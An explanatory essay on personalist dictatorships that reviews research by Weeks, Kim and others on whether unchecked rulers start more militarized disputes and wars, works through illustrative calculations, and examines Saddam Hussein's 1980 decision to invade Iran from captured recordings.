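# Personalist Rule: Its Consequences for War, Nuclear Weapons and Policy, and What AI May Change

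## What personalist rule is and why it might lead to worse decisions

Personalist rule is government in which one person controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no party, army or council can reliably punish or remove that person. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya, Idi Amin's Uganda and Rafael Trujillo's Dominican Republic are standard examples. Policy choices in such regimes reflect "the leader's whims" (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, *Personalism in Democracies*, 2021).

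Many dictators are in a weaker position than this. A general secretary whom a central committee can dismiss, or a general who is president only as long as other generals allow it, has to think about what colleagues will do if a policy fails. Scholars of war long paid little attention to this difference because they mainly compared democracies with everything else. In the late 1990s, the political scientist Barbara Geddes began to sort dictatorships by who holds power inside them. Jessica Weeks then used Geddes's material to ask whether some kinds of dictatorship are more willing to fight than others, in the article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). Other researchers have since asked similar questions about nuclear weapons and economic growth. AI matters to this subject because it may come to do work for which every ruler so far has needed officials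 and soldiers, who can refuse to do it.

### Who can remove the ruler

Weeks sorts dictatorships by whether anyone inside the regime can punish the leader and by whether the people in power are civilians or military officers. She calls the people who can punish a leader a domestic audience, a term that also covers voters in a democracy.

In a party regime, which Weeks calls a "machine", a civilian leader answers to other party officials. One of her cases is the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues eventually dismissed him. In a junta, the leader answers to a group of military officers, as Leopoldo Galtieri did in Argentina in 1982. In a personalist regime, the leader answers to no such group. Weeks calls him a "boss" if he has a civilian background, like Saddam Hussein in Iraq, and a "strongman" if he rose through the army, like Gamal Abdel Nasser in Egypt.

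Some governments are hard to place in these categories. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016), by Reiter, Downes and colleagues, collects reviews of Weeks's book and her reply. In it, Alexander Downes questions how she classifies Japan and Egypt. Weeks counts Japan as a junta when it went to war with China in 1937, although the prime minister was a civilian. She argues that civilian leaders by then knew their survival depended on the military, because naval officers had assassinated a prime minister in 1932 and other officers had attempted a takeover in 1936. Downes would rather treat a civilian government that cannot control its army as a separate type. He also doubts that Nasser was unconstrained in 1967, when his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him. Weeks agreed that Egypt is a difficult case and left it to country experts. If Amer and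 his officers were an audience, Egypt's defeat by Israel that June is no longer an example of what happens to a ruler without one.

The four types also leave out many regimes. Alex Weisiger, another of the reviewers, counted 2,053 country-years in Weeks's data for 1945 to 2000 that fit the typology: 627 of party regimes, 584 of strongmen, 548 of bosses and 294 of juntas. Another 1,446 belong to stable authoritarian governments outside the typology, most of them monarchies, and 1,475 to new and unstable regimes. Weisiger thought that Iran after 1979 and the Gulf monarchies could plausibly count as party regimes, since clerics in Iran and royal families in the Gulf can hold a leader to account. They fall outside the typology because Geddes had not included them in her dataset. Nobody had shown, when Weisiger wrote, whether adding them would change the results.

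### Measuring personalism

Personalism comes in degrees and can change a lot under one ruler. In 1925 Stalin shared the Soviet Politburo with rivals who could outvote him; by the end of 1940 he had had most of them killed.

Weeks measures personalist rule with eight yes/no questions, including whether the leader personally controls the security forces, whether access to high office depends on the leader's favour, and whether the top party body simply approves decisions the leader has already made. A government's score is its share of "yes" answers, and Weeks draws the line between personalist and other regimes at one half. This cutoff loses information because it separates governments with three and five "yes" answers, though they may be much alike, and puts the one with five in the same group as a government with eight.

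The index explains why Weeks's data classify Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers when Geddes's typology classifies them as party rulers. Geddes gave each regime one label for its whole life. The Soviet Communist Party ruled until 1991 and the Chinese party has ruled since 1949, so the party is the obvious label for regimes that long. Weeks went back to the underlying answers and let the score vary over time within a regime. Under Stalin and Mao, the security forces answered to one man and the top party body approved what he had already settled, so Weeks's data classify both men as bosses. The same data classify the Soviet Union under Khrushchev and China after 1976 as party regimes.

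Both codings are defensible because they serve different purposes. Researchers studying how regimes collapse need to account for the fact that each party outlived its dictator, while those studying war need to know whether anybody in Moscow could have stopped Stalin from invading Finland in 1939. Any statistical comparison between personalist rulers and party leaderships depends in part on how those two men are classified, so readers need to know which coding it uses.

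Later work scores regimes on scales instead of sorting them into categories. Joseph Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021) uses dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate three traits for each regime over time: party dominance, military rule and personalism. Separate scales allow a regime to have both a strong party and a dominant leader, which is a fair description of Mao's China. In dictatorships, the evidence for personalism is mostly about the leader's control over the security services and the ruling party: who makes appointments and promotions, who commands, and whether the leader created the organisation. Frantz and colleagues have extended the idea to democracies, using ten indicators covering 1991 to 2020. Eight of the ten concern a leader's career before taking office, and one of the most informative is whether the leader founded the party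 that brought them to power.

Definitions of personalist rule still differ between studies. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) describes it as power concentrated "in an individual or small elite" and analyzes economic growth using six different measures of personalism. A small elite may well include people who can remove the leader, and Weeks would not call such a regime personalist. Findings from the two lines of work therefore support each other only loosely.

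### Disputes are not wars

Most statistical evidence on rulers and conflict concerns militarized disputes. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the standard dataset, defines these as cases in which one state explicitly directs "the threat, display or use of military force short of war" at another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. A dispute may consist of one incident or many, and some escalate into war.

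*The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller 2023) groups a wide range of actions by level of hostility. Threats include threatening to blockade a port or declare war. Displays of force include putting forces on alert, mobilizing them, and fortifying or violating a border. Uses of force include blockades, seizures, attacks and the occupation of territory. War is the level above these, and its usual threshold is a thousand military deaths.

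Very few disputes become wars. Douglas Gibler's team at the University of Alabama identified about 1,900 confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014, and only 80 to 90 of them, fewer than one in twenty, became wars, according to *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data* (2023). Weeks's finding that personalist rulers start more disputes than party leaderships do therefore doesn't show that they start proportionally more wars. One state can start a dispute alone, but a war requires a second state to fight, as Hein Goemans remarked in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues.

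"Starting" a dispute here also means only taking the first militarized action, so a government that mobilizes in response to an economic embargo has started the dispute. When fighting breaks out and nobody can establish who began it, Gibler and Miller list the state with the lower country code as the initiator, a filing convention that does not imply blame. Their dataset grew out of a long argument over the older Correlates of War data. They report thousands of errors in that data and say its maintainers have admitted this. Weeks published both her article and her book before the dataset's 2023 release. Random errors would mostly make a difference between regimes harder to detect. They would mislead only if coders had made more of them, or different ones, for some kinds of government than for others.

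### Why an unchecked ruler might decide badly

In Weeks's account, anyone weighing a war has to estimate four things: the benefits of winning, the costs of fighting, the costs of defeat and the chance of winning. Personalist rule could affect these in three ways.

The simplest reason personalist rule might lead to worse decisions is that nobody can punish the ruler for failure. If a party leader loses a war, colleagues may remove and perhaps imprison him. But a ruler who appoints those colleagues and commands the police who would arrest him can expect to survive. Defeat still harms the country, but the ruler suffers little of that harm.

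*Strongmen and Straw Men* argues that personalist regimes tend to select leaders who are personally more inclined to use force. Someone who has gained sole power by killing or jailing rivals has shown a taste for violence and large risks, and may also want conquest or glory more than a committee chairman would. This selection effect complicates research, because if such people would have been belligerent in any office, the lack of restraint does not cause the wars. The two explanations overlap, though, because colleagues who choose the leader and can remove him also have the chance to keep a violent man from power.

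Finally, frightened subordinates hide bad news. Officials whose careers or lives depend on one person's favour have reason to say what that person hopes to hear. False reports of this kind are central to accounts of Mao's famine. Goemans noted that a ruler surrounded by sycophants may never receive information that contradicts his beliefs. Meanwhile, measures against coups may be weakening his army even as his impression of it improves. Downes described how rulers guard against coups by replacing competent officers with loyal ones, splitting the forces into rival bodies, forbidding neighbouring units to communicate, and cutting realistic training.

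Bad information can also arise without personalist rule. In Downes's account of Egypt in 1967, which draws on work by Risa Brooks, Amer controlled the intelligence agencies and kept them so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about the Israeli military. In this account, the problem came from Amer and Nasser competing for power, not from the fear of a single leader that the theory of personalist rule would expect.

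### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the three mechanisms operate. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and describes no actual ruler. Suppose the value of a war to the ruler is

pB − c − (1 − p)sL

where p is the chance of winning as the ruler believes it to be, B is the prize, c is the cost of fighting, s is the chance that someone punishes the ruler after a defeat, and L is what the ruler loses in that event. Staying at peace is worth zero, so the ruler fights if the result is positive.

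Take p = 0.4, B = 100, c = 20, s = 0.6 and L = 80. The expected prize is 40. Fighting costs 20. The expected punishment is 0.6 × 0.6 × 80, or 28.8. The total is −8.8, and the ruler stays at peace. Changing one number at a time reverses the decision:

| Change | p | B | s | Value of war to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 100 | 0.6 | −8.8 |
| Punishment becomes unlikely | 0.4 | 100 | 0.1 | +15.2 |
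| The ruler is more ambitious | 0.4 | 130 | 0.6 | +3.2 |
| Advisers flatter the ruler | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6 | +20.8 |

The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so the table cannot show which mechanism is strongest. But the mechanisms differ in whether better information could prevent the war. The flattered ruler overestimates the chance of winning, which is still 0.4. The war is really worth −8.8, and an honest general could prevent it. A ruler who is unlikely to be punished, or who values conquest more highly, has judged the odds accurately and still finds the war worth fighting, however bad it may be for everyone else, so better intelligence would not stop it.

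Punishment also changes the odds a ruler will accept. War becomes attractive once the ruler believes the chance of winning is above about 46 percent when s is 0.6, but only about 26 percent when s is 0.1. Rulers who face no punishment should therefore enter more wars that they lose.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that peace is worth zero, which Goemans's main theoretical objection to Weeks calls into question. A leader with a powerful domestic audience may be in danger even without a war. Suppose the ruler in the example has a 20 percent chance of overthrow in peacetime, with the same loss of 80, and that victory abroad would remove the danger. Peace is now worth −16, so the war, at −8.8, is the better choice, as it would be with any chance of overthrow above 11 percent. Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza call this a gamble for resurrection. They argue that the presence of people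 who can remove a leader may push that leader into a war as well as hold one back. The effect depends largely on what those people want. Weeks expects officers to be more willing than party officials to approve of force, so she predicts that juntas will fight more often than party regimes, though less often than rulers who answer to nobody.

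## Do personalist rulers start more wars? The statistical record

Early statistical studies of dictatorships and conflict disagreed about personalist rulers. Mark Peceny and Christopher Butler argued in 2004 that personalist dictators, who need only a small group's support to stay in power, were the dictators most responsible for international conflict (Siverson and Johnson 2016, *Trigger-happy?*). Two years later Brian Lai and Dan Slater, using data for 1950 to 1992, concluded that a regime's tendency to start disputes depended on whether it relied on an army or a party. They reasoned that a ruling party helps a government control society and hold its elite together, and that military governments, which tend to lack such a party, are less secure and start disputes to win support at home (Kim 2016, *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*). Lai and Slater doubted that restraints on the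 leader made much difference.

The two accounts disagree most sharply about civilian dictators whom nobody can remove, such as Saddam Hussein. Peceny and Butler would expect them to be unusually warlike, while Lai and Slater would not. Weeks's 2012 article, *Strongmen and Straw Men*, examines both claims using Lai and Slater's four categories, but it assigns governments to them by different criteria, including the index of personalism.

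### Weeks's comparison of regimes

Each observation in Weeks's data is a pair of states in one year from 1946 to 1999, with one state treated as the possible initiator of a dispute. Iraq and Kuwait in 1990 therefore appear twice, once with each state as the possible initiator. The outcome is whether the possible initiator started a militarized dispute with the other state that year, and the regime variables describe the possible initiator.

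Weeks's theory is about single governments, but she tests it on pairs of states. In her reply to Goemans in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, she argued that the best predictors of conflict, such as distance, shared interests and trade, belong to pairs. A country with hostile neighbours will have more disputes than a remote island under almost any ruler, and a comparison that ignored this could lead researchers to attribute the effects of geography to politics.

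The following coefficients, measured relative to democracies, come from one of her pooled models, which compare all countries with one another. Raising the number e to the power of a coefficient converts it to an odds ratio, which is easier to read.

| Regime of the first state | Coefficient | Odds of starting a dispute, relative to a democracy | Relative to a party regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party regime | −0.459 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
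| Democracy | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 0.515 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Boss | 0.649 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Strongman | 0.832 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

A boss's odds of starting a dispute are therefore about 1.9 times a democracy's and three times a party regime's, but all of these odds are low. If a party regime had a one-in-thirty chance of starting a dispute with a particular neighbour in a given year, a boss in its place would have a chance of about one in eleven.

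The table supports Peceny and Butler on the point where the two accounts clash, because bosses are civilians and still start many disputes. It also shows that having a group able to remove the leader matters far more in civilian regimes, where the odds of starting a dispute are three times as high without one, than in military regimes, where a strongman has about 1.4 times the odds of a junta. A boss has only 1.1 times the odds of a junta. These figures fit Weeks's theory, which predicts that officers restrain leaders less than party officials do. The article's evidence that personalist rulers start more disputes is therefore much stronger when they are compared with party leaderships than with juntas.

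### Defeat and survival

In *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks tested whether rulers who face no punishment lose more of their wars, using data going back to the interwar years. Downes summarized the results for the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues. Party regimes win wars and disputes as often as democracies do. Bosses and strongmen are significantly more likely to lose, but far more likely than constrained leaders to stay in office after a defeat. Junta leaders lose office after a lost war at roughly the same rate as leaders of party regimes and democracies.

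The survival result directly supports a premise of the theory, since these rulers seem to escape punishment for losing. Their high rate of defeat is harder to interpret, because it could come from reckless choices, weak armies or both, and we can't tell which from wins and losses alone. A ruler whose precautions against coups have weakened his army would lose more wars even if he chose them as carefully as anyone else.

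Wars are also rare enough that a few coding decisions can change the results. Weeks reports that juntas lost three of their eight wars, a lower rate than that of personalist regimes. Weisiger pointed out that Japan accounts for four of the eight: the war with China, the Pacific War, and the border wars with the Soviet Union at Changkufeng and Nomonhan. Weeks codes the Pacific War as a defeat and the other three as draws. If Japan also lost to China and at Nomonhan, juntas lost five of eight. If the four conflicts are counted as one unsuccessful war, as Weeks counts Germany's fighting in the same period, juntas lost three of five. Either change would make the juntas' record comparable to that of personalist rulers. Weeks accepted that her findings about juntas and war outcomes rest on few cases.

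### Comparing a country with itself

A pooled comparison can show a large difference between regimes even if regime type has no effect. Suppose two countries are each observed for fifty years. The one in a calm region starts one dispute per decade and the one in a dangerous region starts four, whoever rules them. The calm country has a party regime for forty years and a personalist ruler for ten, while the dangerous country has a party regime for ten years and a personalist ruler for forty.

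The two countries start eight disputes in their combined fifty years of party rule and seventeen in their combined fifty years of personalist rule. The pooled rate is more than twice as high under personalist rulers, though neither country changed its behaviour when its regime changed.

A within-country (fixed-effects) estimate avoids this error by using only changes over time within the same country or pair of countries. In the example, it would correctly return zero. Kim illustrates the difference with Argentina. If military rule makes a country aggressive, Argentina should start more disputes after it changes from civilian to military rule. Evidence that Argentina is more aggressive than Mexico is not enough to show this effect.

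Weeks also ran models of this kind and found smaller differences between regimes. Some of the pooled gap therefore probably reflects lasting features of the countries that personalist rulers govern.

The method has drawbacks. A country that had one kind of regime throughout contributes nothing to the estimated effect of regimes, and a pair of states that never had a dispute drops out, which shrinks Kim's sample from 849,862 observations to 19,836. Coding errors also do more damage. If a coder dates a ruler's takeover of the security services three years late, the error barely affects a pooled comparison, but a within-country estimate depends on that date. The method also doesn't account for causes that change along with the regime. A ruler who expects a war may purge rivals first, and the purge would then appear to have caused the war.

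Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* offers a harder test, because its score for personalism can rise and fall during a regime's life. Existing typologies contain little of this information. With the new score the pooled result held, but the within-country effect fell from 13–23 percent to 8–9 percent and lost statistical significance. (A percentage attached to a continuous score is not comparable with the threefold ratio between bosses and party regimes.)

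The estimate of 8 or 9 percent is still positive, though no longer statistically significant, so the data cannot rule out zero. But a measure that tracks changes in personalism more closely should make a real effect easier to detect, unless the extra variation in the score is mostly noise. The result therefore leaves real doubt about whether a given country becomes more belligerent when its leader gains power over colleagues, which AI might bring about.

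Goemans had made a related objection in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, arguing that nothing in Weeks's theory varies over time. If a regime stayed at peace in 1933 and went to war in 1938, the regime's type cannot explain the timing because that type was the same in both years. He also objected to treating each year as an independent observation, because counting twenty years under one dictator as twenty separate trials makes the results look more certain than they are.

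Weeks replied that she had included fixed effects and had set out to explain differences between regimes. She agreed that later work should add factors that vary within a regime. Her answer is fair given her aim of comparing regimes, because a theory of why some governments get into more disputes on average does not have to predict the year of each dispute. The objection about counting is more serious for the statistics, and Kim's results help address it because he ran the analysis in two ways.

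### Dangerous neighbourhoods

Kim tested whether military governments are belligerent by nature, and his work also produced some of the best evidence on personalist governments. He suspected that territorial threats cause both military rule and conflict. A state that quarrels with a neighbour over land builds a large army. The army gains money, autonomy and political influence, which make it better able to take power. Meanwhile, the quarrel over land keeps causing disputes, whoever is in charge.

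Kim's findings support the first half of this argument. He used two lists of rivalries, one based on how leaders perceived each other and the other requiring at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. Collegial military regimes were about twice as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rivalry on the first list, and about three times as likely on the second. He found no such pattern for other kinds of dictatorship.

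He then repeated the comparison of regimes for 1946 to 2000. In the pooled model, a junta's odds of starting a dispute were about 1.5 times those of a party regime. When he controlled for territorial rivalry, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. The odds for civilian personalist rulers, however, rose slightly with the control, from 2.5 to 2.7 times those of a democracy.

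The second list of rivalries counts past disputes, so controlling for it partly controls for the behaviour under study. A regime that created its own rivalries would therefore look less aggressive than it is. Kim acknowledged that military rulers might start rivalries to strengthen their position and left the question to later research. This is a problem for his conclusion about juntas, but it hardly affects bosses, whose record is just as bad with the control as without it.

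The same type of regime is the most belligerent in both his within-country and pooled estimates. The figures below are odds relative to a democracy and do not control for rivalry.

| Regime of the first state | Pooled comparison | Within the same pair of states |
|---|---|---|
| Party regime | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.2 |

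In Kim's work, bosses still start more disputes than democracies under the stricter method, which makes his evidence more favourable to the theory than Wright's. But their odds of starting a dispute fall from 2.1 times those of party regimes to 1.7 times. In Weeks's pooled model, the ratio was 3.0. Kim's ratios are lower because party regimes look less peaceful in his work. In most of his models of paired states, they start significantly more disputes than democracies do, whereas Weeks found no such difference.

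The two studies may disagree partly because they sort governments differently. Kim's party category includes regimes that combine a ruling party with a dominant individual. His source also labels each regime once for its whole life, as Geddes did, so years of one-man rule that Weeks's index would count as personalist can stay under the party label. If Weeks is right about personalism, sorting regimes this way would produce a narrower gap, as Kim finds.

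The disagreement matters for policy. Dan Reiter, who introduced the roundtable, inferred from Weeks's book that a dictatorship need not become a democracy to be a peaceful neighbour, as long as civilians run it and can restrain their leader. If party regimes have one and a half times a democracy's odds of starting a conflict, restraint by a party only partly substitutes for elections.

Kim also counted how many disputes each country started per year, which bears on Goemans's worry about inflated numbers because it leaves 5,986 observations instead of 849,862. On this count, bosses, the civilian personalist rulers, still start about 1.6 times as many disputes as democracies, a statistically significant difference. The rate for strongmen, their military counterparts, is about 1.1 times that of democracies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

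The size of the bosses' lead also depends on which pairs of states are compared. Most pairs have no realistic prospect of fighting. When Kim kept only pairs that include a major power or lie within 24 miles of each other across water, the odds for a boss fell to about 1.5 times those of a democracy, below the figures for juntas and strongmen, which were both about 1.7. Some of the bosses' record in the full data must therefore come from disputes with distant minor states, which other governments almost never start. Such disputes may reflect a ruler's temperament, but few are likely to become major wars.

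Kim also found that military regimes were unusually prone to disputes over territory but not to other disputes, while bosses were unusually prone only to disputes that were not about territory. If dangerous borders were the hidden cause of bosses' belligerence, one would expect the excess to appear in territorial disputes, so Kim's explanation for juntas does not carry over to civilian personalists.

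### Which governments belong in which category

Agreement between studies means less when they apply the same label to different governments. Siverson and Johnson compared the two datasets that use the four categories. For the years both cover, Weeks's data contain 105 leaders of juntas and Lai and Slater's contain 50, but only 16 leaders appear on both lists. The overlap is much larger when juntas and strongmen are merged into one military group, with 165 leaders in one dataset, 185 in the other and 121 in both. So researchers mostly agree on whether soldiers are in charge, but they agree much less on whether those soldiers can remove their leader, which is the distinction that matters here.

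Weeks, for example, counts Nasser as a strongman, but Kim's main analysis groups Egypt from 1953 to 2008 with the collegial military regimes, because his source records it as a mixture of party, personal and military rule. Nasser's Egypt, one of the standard cases of personalist aggression, therefore counts as a junta in Kim's study. When Kim reran his models with other datasets, including one that used Weeks's measure of personalism, military-led regimes still did not start more disputes than civilian-led ones.

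Because researchers do not agree on a single typology, Siverson and Johnson used three to study how long leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999 waited before starting a first dispute. In four of the five military categories, leaders started their first dispute sooner than the baseline, and strongmen did so soonest. No civilian category, including bosses, differed significantly from the baseline.

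A theory based on restraint alone does not easily explain this. A boss is as free to act as a strongman, so if freedom from punishment were enough, both should act quickly. A new boss may spend his first years disposing of rivals, in which case he starts out with colleagues who can still restrain him. Military experience may matter separately. Kim cites work by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam on more than 2,500 leaders from 1875 to 2004, which found that those who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts.

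Weisiger's objections concern the other half of Weeks's result, that party regimes are peaceful. One was that including the monarchies and other stable autocracies outside her four types might change that finding. In her reply in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Weeks agreed that someone should check, and pointed to a new dataset that Geddes, Wright and Erica Frantz were assembling.

Kim used that dataset but put monarchies in their own category, and found that they started fewer disputes than any other kind of government. In one of his models, a boss is about six times as likely as a monarch to start a dispute. Kim suggests that ruling families may share power through consultative councils, although he notes that nobody had studied monarchies and conflict systematically. If he is right about the councils, counting monarchies among the regimes with an audience would strengthen Weeks's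 result. But monarchies could also be peaceful for unrelated reasons, such as wealth or foreign protection.

Weisiger's other objection was that most party regimes were communist, by his rough count 387 of 627 country-years. Marxist-Leninist leaders believed that history was on their side, and a government that expects its enemies to collapse has good reason to avoid risky wars. Ideology, rather than the central committee, would then explain the caution. But Weisiger's own preliminary check found that the peaceful record came mainly from non-communist party regimes, such as Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, Tanzania, Kenya, and Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad. Weeks agreed that later studies should control for more such factors. The check counts against the simplest version of the ideological explanation, but it also means the theory depends on countries that differ from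 Stalin's Soviet Union or Saddam's Iraq in many ways besides who could dismiss the leader.

### The leader or the regime

None of these comparisons shows whether unrestrained power makes leaders belligerent or belligerent people tend to acquire it. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, examine this selection effect by studying revolutions. Earlier research had found that revolutions tend to bring to power especially aggressive leaders, who want to change the international order and tolerate high risks. Colgan and Weeks show that revolutions also often end in personalist dictatorship, though some produce governments with institutions that can restrain and punish the leader. Revolutions that ended in personalist dictatorship were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict.

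The governments in this comparison all came out of revolutions, and their leaders are more aggressive than average. The type of regime that followed still makes a difference, so institutions seem to matter as well as personality.

A revolutionary who pushes aside his comrades and takes sole control may still have been more ruthless from the start than one who goes on sharing power, and historians would find it hard to measure that ruthlessness independently of what he later did. Colgan and Weeks therefore reduce the scope for the selection effect but don't rule it out. Their own explanation requires both a revolution that brings to power a leader who wants to fight and personalist rule that removes the people who might have stopped him.

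### From disputes to wars

A ruler who starts three times as many disputes may not start three times as many wars, because some disputes are more likely to escalate than others. Fewer than one dispute in twenty becomes a war, so a modest difference in escalation rates could cancel or double the gap. Suppose party regimes start ten disputes and one becomes a war, while bosses start thirty. If bosses' disputes escalate a third as often, perhaps because many are gestures against distant states, each group starts one war.

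Kim offers some evidence on more serious events. The standard data include minor incidents that no leader authorized, which are poor evidence about leaders' decisions. He repeated his tests on disputes in which at least one side used force, and his main findings did not change. He also used a separate list of international crises, which includes only events that made military hostilities more likely and leaves out accidental clashes.

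The order of regimes changed in the within-country estimates for crises. Strongmen had 3.9 times a democracy's odds, party regimes 2.5 times, bosses 2.2 times and juntas 2.1 times. The differences among these four are too uncertain to rank them, but bosses no longer show the higher odds than party regimes that they consistently had in the data on disputes. Since crises are closer to war than most disputes are, this leaves a substantial gap in the evidence that civilian personalists start more wars than party leaderships do.

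In theory, too, disputes need not lead directly to war. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Goemans complained that Weeks had set aside the bargaining model of war. In that model, fighting harms both sides, so some settlement should leave each better off than war would, and the puzzle is why they sometimes fail to reach one. Weeks answered that her argument is about how many such settlements exist.

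An invented example illustrates her answer. Two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting itself, whoever won. The first state can expect 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so it accepts any settlement that gives it at least 30. By the same reasoning, the second state will concede up to 70. Any settlement that gives the first state between 30 and 70 prevents the war. If the first state's ruler personally bears only 5 of the 20, he holds out for at least 45, and the range shrinks from 40 points to 25.

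A peaceful settlement still exists. The ruler demands more and may threaten force to get it, which produces disputes, but his indifference to the costs does not by itself produce a war. If flatterers have also convinced him that his chance of winning is 80 percent, he expects 75 from fighting. His opponent would concede only 70, so no settlement satisfies both sides. If he held the same false belief but bore the full costs of war, he would accept 60. In this example, war is unavoidable only when the ruler is both shielded from the costs and badly informed.

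Another mechanism, suggested by Goemans, is that a dictator such as Stalin or Saddam Hussein makes decisions with so few people that outsiders can learn little about what he wants or would risk. An opponent may then misjudge him as badly as he misjudges the opponent. This would make a personalist ruler's disputes more likely to escalate, whoever started them.

The political scientist Madison Schramm argues that democracies are quick to fight personalist rulers. If so, a count of wars involving such rulers overstates how many they caused, since some happened because a democracy chose to fight a dictator it might have tolerated if he had governed as head of a committee. Data on who started a dispute partly correct for this, because a democracy that makes the first military move counts as the initiator, but they do not correct for a ruler who expects an attack and moves first. Kim tried another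 measure, which identifies the state seeking to change the status quo by force. A boss's odds of being that state were about three times a democracy's in the pooled comparison and 2.7 times within the same pair of states. They were about 2.1 times a party regime's in the pooled comparison, but only 1.4 times within the same pair.

Research that counts wars directly has mostly classified dictators in other ways. In a 2010 study of war onset, Alexandre Debs and Goemans divided dictatorships into civilian, military and royal. According to Kim, they argue that military dictators and monarchs should be involved in more wars than civilian dictators because they can expect death or prison if they lose power, and so dare not make concessions. That would make monarchs among the rulers most prone to war, but Kim's own results rank them last in starting disputes. The two studies use different data and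 ask different questions, but the contrast shows that it is risky to infer a ranking for wars from one for disputes.

On this record, personalist rulers very probably start more militarized disputes than democracies do, and probably more than party regimes. It is reasonable to expect them to start more wars too, because more disputes mean more chances for war and because these rulers more often lose the wars they enter and still stay in office. The threefold ratio in Weeks's pooled model is a poor guide to how many more wars to expect, because it compares different countries, counts mostly small incidents, and shrinks in nearly every stricter test.

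## Iraq under Saddam Hussein: the invasions of Iran and Kuwait

Saddam Hussein taped many of his meetings, and the recordings are direct evidence of how an unrestrained ruler, meeting with his advisers, decides on war, which counts of disputes cannot provide. Saddam, a boss in Weeks's typology, became president in 1979. He invaded Iran in September 1980 and fought it for eight years without winning. In August 1990 he invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove his army out within seven months. He stayed in power until another American-led invasion removed him in 2003.

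### The recordings

American troops captured the tapes in and around Baghdad in 2003, along with many state papers. Kevin Woods and other researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the US Defense Department, have written several histories from them. Woods, Palkki and colleagues screened summaries of more than 7,000 audio files for *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (2010), which includes passages from 87 recordings. Historians seldom get records like these; only 11 minutes of Hitler talking in private survive on tape, for example.

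The surviving records have large gaps. The regime burned some of its papers before it fell, many recordings start or stop mid-conversation, and nobody has found a list of what Saddam recorded. Woods and colleagues think advisers sometimes misled Saddam because they feared him or wanted to hide things from rivals. A tape is therefore good evidence of what somebody told Saddam but weaker evidence of what that person believed.

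There is a recording of a meeting held six days before the attack on Iran, but nothing comparable has turned up for the invasion of Kuwait. Woods (2008), in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, could not establish when in the summer of 1990 Saddam decided to invade, and attributes this to Saddam's habit of making important decisions in small groups that kept no record.

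### Iran, 1980

Saddam's quarrel with Iran was partly about the Shatt al-Arab, the river that forms the southern end of the border between the two countries. In 1975 Iraq agreed to share it, and in return Iran stopped helping Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq. Saddam resented the bargain, and later told colleagues that Iraq had been down to three heavy bombs and had no choice. In 1979 revolutionaries overthrew the shah of Iran, and the new government urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam and incited attempts to kill members of his circle.

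On 1 July 1980 Iraqi military intelligence reported that Iran could neither mount a wide offensive nor defend itself on a large scale. According to a report of 29 July, ten thousand Iranian officers had been dismissed or had retired, and another hundred were leaving every day. These assessments were broadly right, since the revolutionaries had purged the shah's army. But they described the army as it stood that summer, and gave little indication of how many Iranians would volunteer to fight if Iraq invaded.

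On 16 September Saddam met the Revolutionary Command Council, formally Iraq's highest decision-making body, and the leadership of the ruling Ba'ath party. Iraqi troops had already seized several disputed border posts. He now wanted the whole river, and said Iraq would have to use force to "impose our political will" on Iran. He did not want a full-scale war, raids on cities or burning oil installations. He expected Iran to give way under pressure. If it did not, he thought Iraqi troops could reach the Iranian heartland.

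Two of those present saw the danger. Abu Bashar called the decision great, but asked how Iraq would keep the war short, because a long one would drain its resources and the superpowers might be content to drain both countries. Abu Hasan warned that taking the river could lead to full-scale war. He said that Iran had the better navy, that Moscow would not supply ammunition for long, and that Ayatollah Khomeini, the only man in Tehran who could make a decision, was stubborn.

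Saddam agreed that a long war would be dangerous, but instead of becoming more cautious, he concluded that Iraq must hit Iran hard enough to get a quick result. Another speaker assured him that Iran would not react on a large scale. In the passages that Woods and colleagues publish, nobody proposes calling off the attack.

Iraq invaded on 22 September and took the border city of Khorramshahr a month later. Saddam had probably hoped that the Arabs of south-western Iran would rise in support, but most did not. By the autumn of 1981 the offensive had stalled. Iran then pushed into Iraqi territory, and the fighting went on until a ceasefire in August 1988.

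Woods and colleagues put the total for the Iran-Iraq War at nearly a million casualties, a term that usually covers the wounded as well as the dead. The historian Terry Anderson, reviewing an article by Hal Brands on the decision to invade Iran, writes that many hundreds of thousands of people died on both sides combined. Iraq ended the war owing an estimated $80 billion to Arab states, Western governments and other creditors, according to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023).

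At the 1980 meeting, Abu Bashar and Abu Hasan told Saddam most of what was about to go wrong, which fits poorly with the idea that personalist rulers blunder because frightened subordinates hide bad news. But the two men had no way to stop him, and he was free to take only the advice that suited him.

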